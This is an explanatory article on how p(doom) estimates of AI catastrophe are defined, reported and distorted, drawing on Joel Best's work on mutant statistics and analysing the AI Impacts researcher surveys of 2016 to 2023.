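# P(doom) figures and distorted statistics in the public debate over AI risk

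## What does p(doom) mean, and where did it come from?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People who work on AI risk shared such estimates with each other for years before journalists and campaigners began using them.

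Anyone who has followed the subject has probably seen two of these figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did early work on neural networks and resigned from Google in 2023, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The other figure, the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, goes back to surveys by the research group AI Impacts.

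Hinton's figure is one man's credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The claim about researchers combines two different kinds of percentage. "Half" is a proportion of the people surveyed, which anyone with the survey answers could check. The "10%" is a credence that each of those people stated or exceeded, not a measured risk.

A p(doom) is a credence, or degree of confidence, rather than a measured frequency. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), gives a contrasting example in John Graunt, a London merchant who used the city's parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before their sixth birthday. Other people could redo his sums from the same records, and the next year's deaths could show that he was wrong. No such records exist for extinction by AI. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* puts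 it, someone who gives a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of comparable cases. They mean that they are about as confident of it as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of five.

People often state credences, about elections or whether a meeting will be useful, and there is nothing wrong with doing so. But people have long disagreed about whether a credence about something that has never happened can carry any information. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a recent BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

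### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The programmer Tim Tyler made the earliest known use of the term in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the long-term future. Tyler was writing about the end of the world in general, with no particular stress on AI, and asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Tyler suspected that attention-seeking was part of the reason and gave the example of the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*.

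There are few records of the term from the next decade or so. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion in late 2021, when it may already have been common in private talk. It suited the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, who habitually attach probabilities to their beliefs, and AI researchers in their circle adopted it as a shorthand. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a later LessWrong post, describes how its author might ask someone at a leading AI company for their number. To its author, an answer below 1% suggests that the person does not know the arguments, so the conversation starts with those. An answer of 80% means the two already agree on the large picture and can discuss what an employee in that position ought to do.

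Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, did not coin the term p(doom). Many people assume he did, but he dislikes the term. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up arrival dates for advanced AI at parties, and that they then invented p(doom) and swapped that instead.

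The term "P(doom)" became widely known in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI, and in May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, who argued that the fears were overblown, wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering "P(doom)" predictions for months. On 6 December the columnist Kevin Roose wrote an article about the term in *The New York Times*. A day later Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained it to general readers as a score out of 100, where 80 makes you a "doomer".

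The *Times* article called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to the phrase because nobody has measured or calculated anything, and calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk is right that one person's p(doom) is not a statistic. A survey median is one, but it describes only the respondents' answers.

### Outcome, deadline and condition

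The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that many expert predictions are too vague for anyone to hold the expert to account. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy was to give each forecast an objective measure and a deadline. A p(doom) needs both, along with a statement of what the speaker is assuming, before anyone can compare it with another.

Definitions of p(doom) differ first in which outcome counts as doom. *Disambiguating Doom*, another LessWrong post, lists several possibilities: billions of people might die while others survive, every human might die, or the future might lose much or all of its potential value. The last could happen with people still alive, for instance under the permanent rule of machines. Journalists' definitions also differ. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable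 than any human) destroys humanity. Eisikovits defines it as the probability of "a large-scale catastrophe". If a terrorist used a chatbot to help build a virus that killed fifty million people, that would count as doom under Eisikovits' definition but not under Axios'.

The choice of outcome can change the number a lot even when the speaker's beliefs stay the same. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave about 20% for AI killing everybody and about 70% for some sort of catastrophe. The campaign group PauseAI, which keeps a public list of p(doom) figures, notes that in one study the same experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%. Sometimes the answer is about a different outcome from the question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was asked for his p(doom),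 and headlines now use that term for the 25% he gave. But in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), his answer is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean human extinction.

Two people can also make almost the same forecast but give very different p(doom) figures, because they count different outcomes as doom. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) imagines a pair who both expect AI to take control away from humanity and both doubt that it will kill everyone. One says "90%", referring to the loss of control. The other says "5%", referring to the deaths, and regards the loss of control as an acceptable tradeoff. They disagree about whether the loss of control matters, but their figures make it look as if they disagree about what will happen.

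People who give a p(doom) omit the time frame more often than any other detail. PauseAI warn readers of their own list that speakers often leave it out. King has seen the term used for the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years and for the chance that it does so within 80 to 200, and reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that it ever happens. Newspapers could quote two speakers at "10%" when one means within ten years and the other means within a century. If the danger is the same every year, the first estimate implies about a 55% chance of doom over 75 years, while the second implies only about a 1% chance in the first ten years.

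Actual forecasts also change with the date, though rarely so evenly. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. Harford reports that the forecasts put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%, so a reader needs to know the cause of the catastrophe as well as its size. Even careful critics sometimes get dates wrong. In an essay meant to calm people down, Shendruk correctly quotes an Anthropic researcher's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives it as the chance that AI destroys us "by 2030". The earlier date makes the claim much more alarming than the original.

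The condition is the hardest of these to spot, because a speaker can leave it out without noticing. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another happens. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposes splitting p(doom) into the probability that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work a human can) and the probability of doom given that they do.

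Here is how the split works, with superintelligence in place of general intelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe this century if they do. For simplicity, suppose also that the researcher sees no chance of an AI catastrophe without superintelligence. The overall probability is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10%.

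This researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if superintelligence is built, and the overall chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. A reporter could truthfully quote either figure. But a reader who mistakes the 20% for the overall risk will think that risk is twice as high as the researcher does, and one who mistakes the 10% for the risk of building superintelligence will think it is half as high.

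People can also reach the same overall figure for different reasons. Someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving this century, but regards catastrophe as certain if it does, will also report 10%. That person would argue with a sceptic about whether the technology is coming, while our researcher would argue mostly about whether engineers can make it safe. One of Yudkowsky's complaints in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* is that people with the same number "may have wildly different models".

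Another of those complaints is that a useful figure would be "action-conditional", meaning it would state what people are assumed to be doing about the danger in the meantime. Axios quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", because the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. On that view, the probability is high if nobody responds and lower once the response is counted, and a single number can give only one of the two. The post about Yudkowsky suggests that people should at least separate doom "all-things-considered" from doom if we build superintelligence soon, with present techniques. A commenter there objects that developers will not use present techniques, so the second number may be far too high as a forecast, and listeners will treat it as one anyway.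 The objection seems fair, but it applies only when people repeat the number without its condition.

### Median and mean

Anyone reporting a survey also has to choose how to summarize many credences in one figure. If five researchers answer a question about catastrophe with 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the median is 5%, the middle answer when they are ranked. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which is 76 divided by 5, or 15.2%. The 50% answer alone accounts for 10 of those 15.2 percentage points.

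Both summaries are correct, and they differ by a factor of three. The mean and median also differ in the real surveys. Cosmos Institute cites a mean of about 14% among AI researchers, while PauseAI mentions medians of 5 to 10% for 2023, depending on the design of the question. Writers can accurately report either the higher mean or the lower median, depending on whether they want a large or small number.

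The median does not show how far apart the answers are. If the most worried of the five had said 99% instead of 50%, the median would still be 5%, though the mean would rise to 25%. The median would also be 5% if all five had said 5%, or if they had said 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 90%. Someone who knows only the median therefore cannot tell whether the field agrees or has split into two camps. The median is also just the middle answer among the people who replied, not the chance of the event itself.

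If the median answer in a survey is 10%, at least half of the respondents said 10% or more, and at least half said 10% or less (anyone who said exactly 10% counts in both groups). "Half of researchers see at least a 10% chance" and "half of researchers see at most a 10% chance" can therefore describe the same replies, but a reader who sees only the first will get a different impression of what researchers think than a reader who sees only the second. The sociologist Joel Best uses the term "mutant statistic" for a figure whose meaning has changed as people repeated it, whether by losing its deadline, its condition or the question behind it.

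## How do numbers change as they are repeated?

The mutant statistic that Best (2001), in *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics*, nominates as possibly the worst social statistic ever came to him in a student's dissertation proposal. The proposal opened with a sentence from a 1995 journal article: "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." Best assumed that the student had miscopied it. He went to the library, looked up the article and found exactly the same words. (The essay is an excerpt from Best's book *Damned Lies and Statistics*, which came out the same year and which he updated in 2012.)

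Suppose that guns killed just one American child in 1950. If the number doubled every year, it would reach 1,024 in 1960. By 1965 it would be 32,768, but the FBI counted only 9,960 criminal homicides of adults and children that year. It would pass a billion in 1980, more than four times the population of the United States. In 1995, after 45 doublings, it would be about 35 trillion.

The article's author told Best that the figure came from the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group. The group's 1994 yearbook contains a similar sentence: "The number of American children killed each year by guns has doubled since 1950." This means that about twice as many children were killed in 1994 as in 1950. The author had moved the words about the year, so they described the doubling instead of the deaths. One doubling in 44 years is growth of about 1.6% a year, while the reworded sentence means 100%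 a year. Forrest (2001), in a review of the book, points out that the author made this change just by trying to repeat the original.

Best also questions the original statistic. The US population grew by about 73% over the same period, so gun deaths of children per head rose by only about 16% (2 ÷ 1.73 = 1.16). Some of the group's statistics on violence count everyone under 25 as a child, and counts of gun deaths often include suicides and accidents. These points don't make the yearbook's sentence false, but someone could quote it word for word and still leave readers thinking that the murder of children had become twice as common.

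### Figures that are bad from the start

Best distinguishes statistics that are "born bad" from sound ones that mutate. A statistic can be born bad because somebody guessed, the definition was too loose, the sample was poor, or a survey question was confusing. That last risk is one reason to look closely at the questions in surveys of AI researchers.

Best (2004), in *More Damned Lies and Statistics*, uses the death toll from falling coconuts as an example of a pure guess. Journalists liked to compare other dangers with the 150 people supposedly killed by coconuts each year. Nobody counts these deaths, and the medical literature has only a few reports of injuries.

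Loose definitions produced some of the alarm in 1996 about arson at black churches in the United States. George Leef, reviewing Joel Best's book *Damned Lies and Statistics* for the free-market foundation FEE in 2002, explains that campaigners counted every church fire as arson, including fires that could not have had a racial motive. Leef also repeats Best's example of a poor sample, the claim that 83% of Internet traffic was pornography. The researcher had sampled "precisely that portion of the Internet where pornographic images were concentrated". Leef blames such numbers on people who want more government, but Best does not share that view and finds bad statistics on the left and the right, and among activists, corporations and government agencies.

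The distinction matters to anyone who wants to correct a figure, because a mutant statistic usually began as a more accurate sentence that a patient reader can find. Best found one by writing to the article's author and asking for the source. The coconut figure has no original to find.

### How sound figures mutate

Best describes four kinds of mutation: generalization, transformation, confusion and compound errors.

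Generalization means stretching a finding beyond the people or cases it came from. One of Best's examples is the claim that 10% of the population is gay or lesbian. Case (2001), in *"Mutant Statistics," "Stats Wars," and Other Abuses of Descriptive Statistics*, follows Best in tracing it to Alfred Kinsey's 1948 report on male sexuality. Kinsey reported that 10% of the males in his sample had gone through a period of three years or more, at some point from age 16 to 55, when they were almost exclusively homosexual. He had gone out of his way to interview gay men and ex-convicts, and he observed that the figure did not cover all men. People who repeated the figure left out the sample and the three-year period, and applied it to women too. The most accurate surveys Best knew of in 2001 suggested a figure of no more than 3% of American adults.

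In a transformation, the number stays the same but people change what it counts. An estimate that 150,000 young American women had anorexia became a claim that 150,000 women died of it every year. Publishers Weekly's *Damned Lies and Statistics* notes that only about 55,500 American women between 15 and 44, the ages at which most cases occur, died each year from all causes, so the claim could not be true. Doctors put anorexia on about 70 death certificates a year, though they may have missed some cases.

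Confusion happens when people garble a figure because they do not understand the calculation behind it. John McGowan's *Damned Lies and Statistics*, on Math Blog, mentions that Best's examples include the odds ratio, which reporters often misread. Suppose, for example, that doctors send 90 of every 100 men with chest pain for a test, and 80 of every 100 women. The odds of getting the test are 90 to 10 for men, which is 9, and 80 to 20 for women, which is 4. The odds ratio is 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44. A reporter might write that women are 44% as likely as men to get the test, when they are about 89% as likely (80 ÷ 90).

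People can also garble a figure by leaving out a qualification. The advice to drink eight glasses of water a day, another of Best's examples, goes back to an analysis that recommended that much water but noted that most of it would ordinarily come from food.

Compound errors occur when someone uses one bad figure to calculate another. In the 1990s people claimed that a third of teenage suicides in the United States, about 1,500 deaths a year, involved gay or lesbian adolescents. According to Case, Best found that the calculation combined Kinsey's 10% with another dubious fraction and a simple arithmetic error. With more credible assumptions, Best got about 6%, or around 270 deaths. These errors grow quickly because the calculation multiplies them. If three numbers are each 50% too high, their product is about 3.4 times the correct figure (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), and readers who see only the product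 cannot detect the error.

### The missing children

Best had been working on such figures since the 1980s, when American activists campaigned about missing children. In his 1987 paper on the campaign, he studied claims-making, the sociologists' term for persuading others that a condition is a problem that needs action. He examined how the campaigners put together definitions, terrible examples and estimates of the problem's size. One widespread claim, which Best returned to in 2004, was that nearly two million children went missing each year, including 50,000 kidnapped by strangers.

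Another popular figure was one million missing children a year. McGowan, in a review for Math Blog, traces it to about 800,000 reports to the FBI, which activists rounded up. Most of those children were gone only briefly, and many were teenage girls who were with their boyfriends without their parents' permission. But campaigners often implied that the children had been abducted and murdered, citing the number next to cases like that of Adam Walsh, a six-year-old whose killing in 1981 horrified the country. The United States had about 62 million children, so if strangers had been taking a million a year, a school with 600 pupils would have lost about ten every year.

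The FBI's figure for abductions by strangers was about 78, against the activists' 50,000. Reporters at *The Denver Post* won a Pulitzer Prize for a 1985 investigation that debunked the campaign's numbers. In a favourable review of Best's book about mutant statistics, McGowan describes the 50,000 as children "abducted and killed by strangers", but Best reports only the claim that strangers kidnapped them. If McGowan added the killings himself, he created a new mutant statistic. The addition also makes the claim impossible, since the whole country had only 18,690 homicides of any kind in 1984.

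When the American press began to talk of an epidemic of child abductions in 2002, some reporters answered that kidnappings were falling, citing a drop in the FBI's caseload from the year before. Best thinks both sides had weak evidence. The FBI handles only a few kidnappings, and local police forces differ in which reports they pass on, so a drop in its caseload might have nothing to do with how many children were kidnapped.

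### Why bad numbers spread

Often nobody knows how big a problem is. Criminologists call the cases that never reach any record the "dark figure". Missing children are hard to count even when somebody reports them, because people disagree about the age limit, how long a child has to be gone, and whether to include runaways or children whose divorced father has kept them for the weekend. Activists tend to believe the dark figure is large, so they guess high.

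People also want a number before there is a good one. *Damned Lies and Statistics* (Best, 2012) explains that reporters press activists to estimate how many people a problem affects, because numbers look like hard facts. Activists know that a big number makes a problem look urgent, and reporters know that it makes a better story.

Officials often have the opposite incentive. In 1833 reformers reported that New York City had "not less than 10,000" prostitutes. In 1872, when the city was much bigger, the police counted 1,223. The reformers wanted the authorities to act, and the police wanted to show that they were doing a good job. During Ronald Reagan's presidency activists said that three million Americans were homeless and the administration said 300,000. Best also mentions the Tobacco Institute, an industry body that spent decades disputing every finding that smoking was harmful. Pressure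 can therefore push a figure down as well as up, depending on who is quoting it.

Repetition hides where a number came from, which Best calls "number laundering". An activist gives a reporter a guess, the reporter prints it, and a politician quotes the newspaper. The next activist can now cite the politician. In a passage that FEE's reviewer quotes, Best writes that such figures "become harder to challenge because everyone has heard them". The graduate student who copied the sentence about gun deaths properly cited a professional journal in a footnote, which made the claim look more reliable than it was.

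Few people check the numbers they repeat. The editor of that journal evidently did not work out what doubling every year would mean. Case repeats a remark, which Best borrows from the *Dilbert* cartoonist Scott Adams, that reporters can research a story painstakingly or write down whatever people tell them, and "both approaches pay the same".

Best partly blames mutant statistics on innumeracy: many people have no feel for the difference between a million and a billion. But he concludes that innumeracy can't explain everything, and McGowan agrees. In studying claims that America is short of scientists and engineers, McGowan found the same habits among people with excellent mathematical skills. This looks to him more like wishful thinking, or a readiness to accept whatever fits one's existing opinion. If that is right, highly numerate people, such as those debating AI risk, can produce mutant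 statistics just as easily.

Correcting a figure does not always get rid of it. For more than twenty years, advertisers, journalists and others repeated that the average American woman becomes a widow at 56. Demographers calculated that the true average was 65 in 1970 and about 69 in 1988. Best thinks the figure of 56 may have lasted because no official agency collects the data. Even after someone thoroughly debunks a figure, the old articles that repeat it stay in databases, where other writers can find them.

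### Singer's five minutes of thought

In 1971, thirty years before Best's book, the policy analyst Max Singer wrote an article about what he called mythical numbers. *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (Tufte, 2006) reprints it in full. Singer disputed a common estimate that heroin addicts in New York City stole property worth $2 billion to $5 billion a year. Research organizations, politicians and the US attorney general all used such estimates.

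The usual calculation began with 100,000 addicts who each spent $30 a day on heroin, or about $1.1 billion a year in total. Thieves get only about a quarter of what stolen goods are worth, so the addicts would have to steal goods worth more than $4 billion a year. That total is too high, though each step sounds reasonable, because addicts spent a good part of their lives in jail and paid for much of their heroin by dealing in it or through prostitution. They also stole some cash, which they could spend at its full value.

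Singer then estimated how much all thieves in New York stole, since addicts could not have stolen more than that. If shoplifters took 1% of the city's $15 billion in retail sales, that would be $150 million. If burglars robbed one in five of its 2.5 million households and took $200 each time, that would add $100 million. If muggers robbed one New Yorker in ten, 800,000 robberies of $100 each would add $80 million. (The reprinted article has $8 million, which must be an error.) The total is about $330 million, and addicts did not commit every theft. Singer thought $250 million was a better estimate of what addicts stole, though perhaps a little high.

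None of Singer's inputs was precise, but he said he would be very surprised if they were wrong by a factor of ten, and that a factor of two would hardly affect the conclusion. The method works because the total volume of theft limits how much addicts can steal, just as deaths from all causes limit how many people can die of anorexia. A p(doom) can't be checked against a total like this, although anyone can still check whether a newspaper has quoted one correctly.

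Singer also found figures that were bad from the start. In the early 1950s a Senate committee under Estes Kefauver put illegal and other gambling in the United States at $20 billion a year. One source had given the committee a figure of $12 billion and another $30 billion, and a staff member admitted that they had picked $20 billion "as the balance of the two".

Singer still thought heroin was a serious problem, even with a smaller number. He called $250 million "an awful lot of money" and pointed out that the fear and the changes in neighbourhoods harmed the city far more than the loss of the stolen goods. Thirteen years later, Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, was still questioning the common estimates of how many addicts there were and how much crime they committed.

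### Honest mistakes and unavoidable choices

The best-known popular book on bad statistics is Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics*, but *Lies, Calculations and Constructions* (Best, 2005) argues that lying does not explain most of them. Sincere advocates who are not good with numbers often spread bad statistics. The people who repeated the anorexia figure, one of Best's examples, cared about a real illness and had no reason to doubt a number that supported them. People can also mislead with accurate numbers. Supporters of gun control cite the number of children killed with guns, while opponents cite the number of citizens who use guns to defend themselves, and both numbers may be correct.

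Best's other main point is that even good statistics depend on choices about what to count, how to count it and whom to include. The official US unemployment rate counts people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. It leaves out those who have given up looking and those who want full-time work but have only a part-time job. When Best was writing, these two groups together outnumbered the officially unemployed. The official rate is still a good statistic for many purposes, provided people know what it leaves out.

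Choices of this kind can make honest counts differ widely. After the Million Man March in Washington in October 1995, the US Park Police measured the area of the crowd from overhead photographs, allowed 3.6 square feet for each person and arrived at about 400,000 people. Louis Farrakhan, the Nation of Islam's leader, accused the Park Police of racism. A Boston University team examined the same photographs and estimated 870,000, give or take 25%, then later lowered its estimate to 837,000. Case calculates that this leaves each person about 1.8 square feet, roughly the space in a packed elevator. Studies that Best cites found that people listening to speakers spread out until they have 5.7 to 8.5 square feet each. At that spacing, the area the Park Police measured would hold only about 170,000 to 250,000 people.

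The estimates depended mostly on how much room each person was assumed to take up, and some assumptions were much more plausible than others. Best complains that days after the march, journalists had still not told readers how much room people in a crowd usually take up, which would have let readers judge the numbers for themselves.

### Questions to ask of a figure

Best wants people to be critical of statistics, rather than naive or cynical. Naive readers accept whatever number they see. He also describes the "awestruck", who know they do not understand statistics and treat them as a kind of magic. Cynics assume every number is a lie, so they give up their best way to tell how large a problem is or whether a policy works. Many people are cynical only about their opponents' numbers, and Best advises them to examine their own side's numbers just as closely.

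Nobody has time to trace every figure in the news, and Best does not ask them to. A critical reader can reserve judgment and look further when a number matters. He warns that no checklist will ever be complete, but most of his questions fit into a short one. The last question here is Singer's:

- Who produced the number, and what did they want it to show?
- How could anyone know this? Did somebody count, estimate or guess?
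- What exactly does the number count, and how broad is the definition?
- Whom did the researchers study or ask, and do those people resemble everyone the claim is about?
- What was the wording of the question?
- Does the sentence in front of you still mean what the original one meant?
- Are there competing figures, and which choices explain the difference?
- If the number were true, what else would have to be true?

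## What did the surveys of AI researchers ask, and what did they find?

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe comes from a source anyone can look up, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts sent this long questionnaire to researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led all four rounds. Many of the questions are about when AI will be able to do particular things, such as fold laundry or write a bestselling novel, and only a few are about disaster.

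In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was the same in 2022 and 2023. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the first results of the 2022 survey within days of its closing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, reported the 2023 survey. In October 2025 the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that covers both surveys.

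### The people who answered

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts invited 4,271 researchers to take a survey. All had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They were a random half of the authors, because AI Impacts was sharing its address list with another survey. Of those invited, 738 (17%) replied.

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to all the authors it could find and expanded from two venues to six, adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 1,607 of the messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Authors from the four new venues answered much like those from the original two, so the wider pool probably does not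 explain the differences between the two years.

Respondents were paid volunteers. In 2022 the team tried several offers and settled on $50. In 2023 it first ran a small experiment, offering $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. Those offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those initially offered nothing. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was good pay.

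The money was meant to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. For the same reason, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People still dispute whether the 15% who replied were typical of those who did not.

### One question for everyone

Almost all respondents answered a question about what they expected from "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day, and then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run". The averages for the two years were:

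| Outcome | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| "On balance good" | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| "More or less neutral" | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| "On balance bad" | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 14% | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because each person's answers had to. The medians add up to only 75% because the person in the middle for one outcome is usually not the person in the middle for another.

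These answers are conditional probabilities, so even a researcher who doubted that anyone would ever build such machines could give a high one. The question also has no deadline, and it leaves respondents to decide for themselves what is as bad as extinction. Grace writes that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so in 2022 she added questions explicitly about extinction.

### Three versions of the extinction question

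The broadest question was how likely people thought it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second group got a narrower version, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version identical to the broad one except for the words "within the next 100 years".

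No respondent saw more than one of these versions. In 2023 the survey software randomly assigned the broad version to about half the respondents and each of the other two to about a quarter. Only 655 people answered the version with the deadline. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that most of the other 2,100 answered one of the other two versions, though some readers have concluded that they refused to answer. In total, 95% of respondents answered some version.

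Dividing respondents among different questions keeps a questionnaire short and shows how much the answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

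The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who were asked to name the year when every task would have a 50% chance of being feasible said, on average, that it was 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability at fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years.

Unlike the five-outcome question, the extinction questions do not tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so the answers should already allow for the chance that it never does. Only the 100-year version has a deadline. All three count "disempowerment" along with extinction, because AI Impacts wanted to include futures in which some people survive but humanity is effectively finished. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was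 a small part. Some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments.

### The answers

| Year | Question | People answering | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, any cause | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under half |
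| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, any cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, any cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

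The two entries in words follow from the medians of 5% and 10%.

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, depending on the question. "Half of AI researchers" is close to the top of that range. Across the three extinction questions combined, about 47% of the people who answered gave 10% or more.

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues correctly describe the top figure as the share who gave "at least" 10%. In one passage of the journal article, they instead write "greater than 10%", which can't be right because the median for that question was exactly 10%, so no more than half can have gone above it.

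Only 162 people answered the question about control in 2022, so the extinction figures from that year come from a small sample. Even if those people were a perfect random sample of the field, the share who put the risk at 10% or more would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 4 points for the 661 who answered in 2023. The 2023 survey is therefore the better source for a single number, although the "half" that people repeat comes from the 2022 answers.

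Respondents disagreed too widely for any of these medians to represent a consensus. In 2022 a quarter of them put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at zero, while nearly half put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 3% of respondents in 2016 and 9% in 2022 put the chance at 50% or more.

A writer could accurately cite the surveys to report either falling or steady concern among researchers between 2022 and 2023, depending on the question. On the five-outcome question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the broad extinction question hardly changed, with a mean of 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023.

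### A narrower danger with a higher number

In the table, the median estimate was 10% for human extinction caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, because the broader question covers that case along with all the others, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held roughly the same opinions. No individual contradicted themselves, since each answered only one question, but the two groups' answers were inconsistent with each other.

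Grace noticed this at once and called the result "weirdly more". She suggested that it might come from chance differences between the people who got each question, because the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers and few choose anything between those two, so a small difference between groups can double the median. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the broad question gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. On the question about control, 51% did, and the median was 10%.

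That explains why the gap looks so big, but probably not why it exists. The means, which don't jump in this way, differ in the same direction. Based on the published standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one in 2022 (4.8 percentage points) between two random groups roughly one time in twelve, which is quite compatible with Grace's suggestion. But the gap appeared again in 2023, in much larger groups, and by the same estimate chance would produce a difference as big as that one (3.2 points) less than one time in a hundred.

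The wording is more likely the cause. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story to be more probable than the general category it belongs to, because the story is easier to picture. Unlike "future AI advances", the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how the disaster would happen. Respondents who had given little or no thought to loss of control may have given a higher number when the question mentioned it.

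If so, the higher figure is not simply an error. People asked the broad question may have forgotten some of the dangers and answered too low, or people asked the narrow one may have been swayed by the scenario it described and answered too high. We can't tell which from the survey. But it does show that a few words in the question can make the difference between an answer of 5% and one of 10%, so it makes little sense to argue about which figure is what researchers really think.

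AI Impacts nevertheless argues that the results support a firm minimum. If some people say that the risk is at least 5% within a century, and others say it is at least 5% from loss of control alone, then the risk from all causes and for all time should be at least 5%. The logic is good, but it relies on the rule that a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one, and respondents' answers broke that rule. The minimum doesn't really need this argument, though, because the people who got the broad question gave a median of 5% directly.

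The answers with and without the deadline are consistent. The mean was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no time limit, as we would expect if respondents thought most of the danger would come this century or soon after.

Two of the means are also hard to reconcile. In 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" was only 9%, although respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Without that assumption, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%. Removing the assumption should raise the probability only if AI would be more dangerous without reaching that level, and few people can have thought so.

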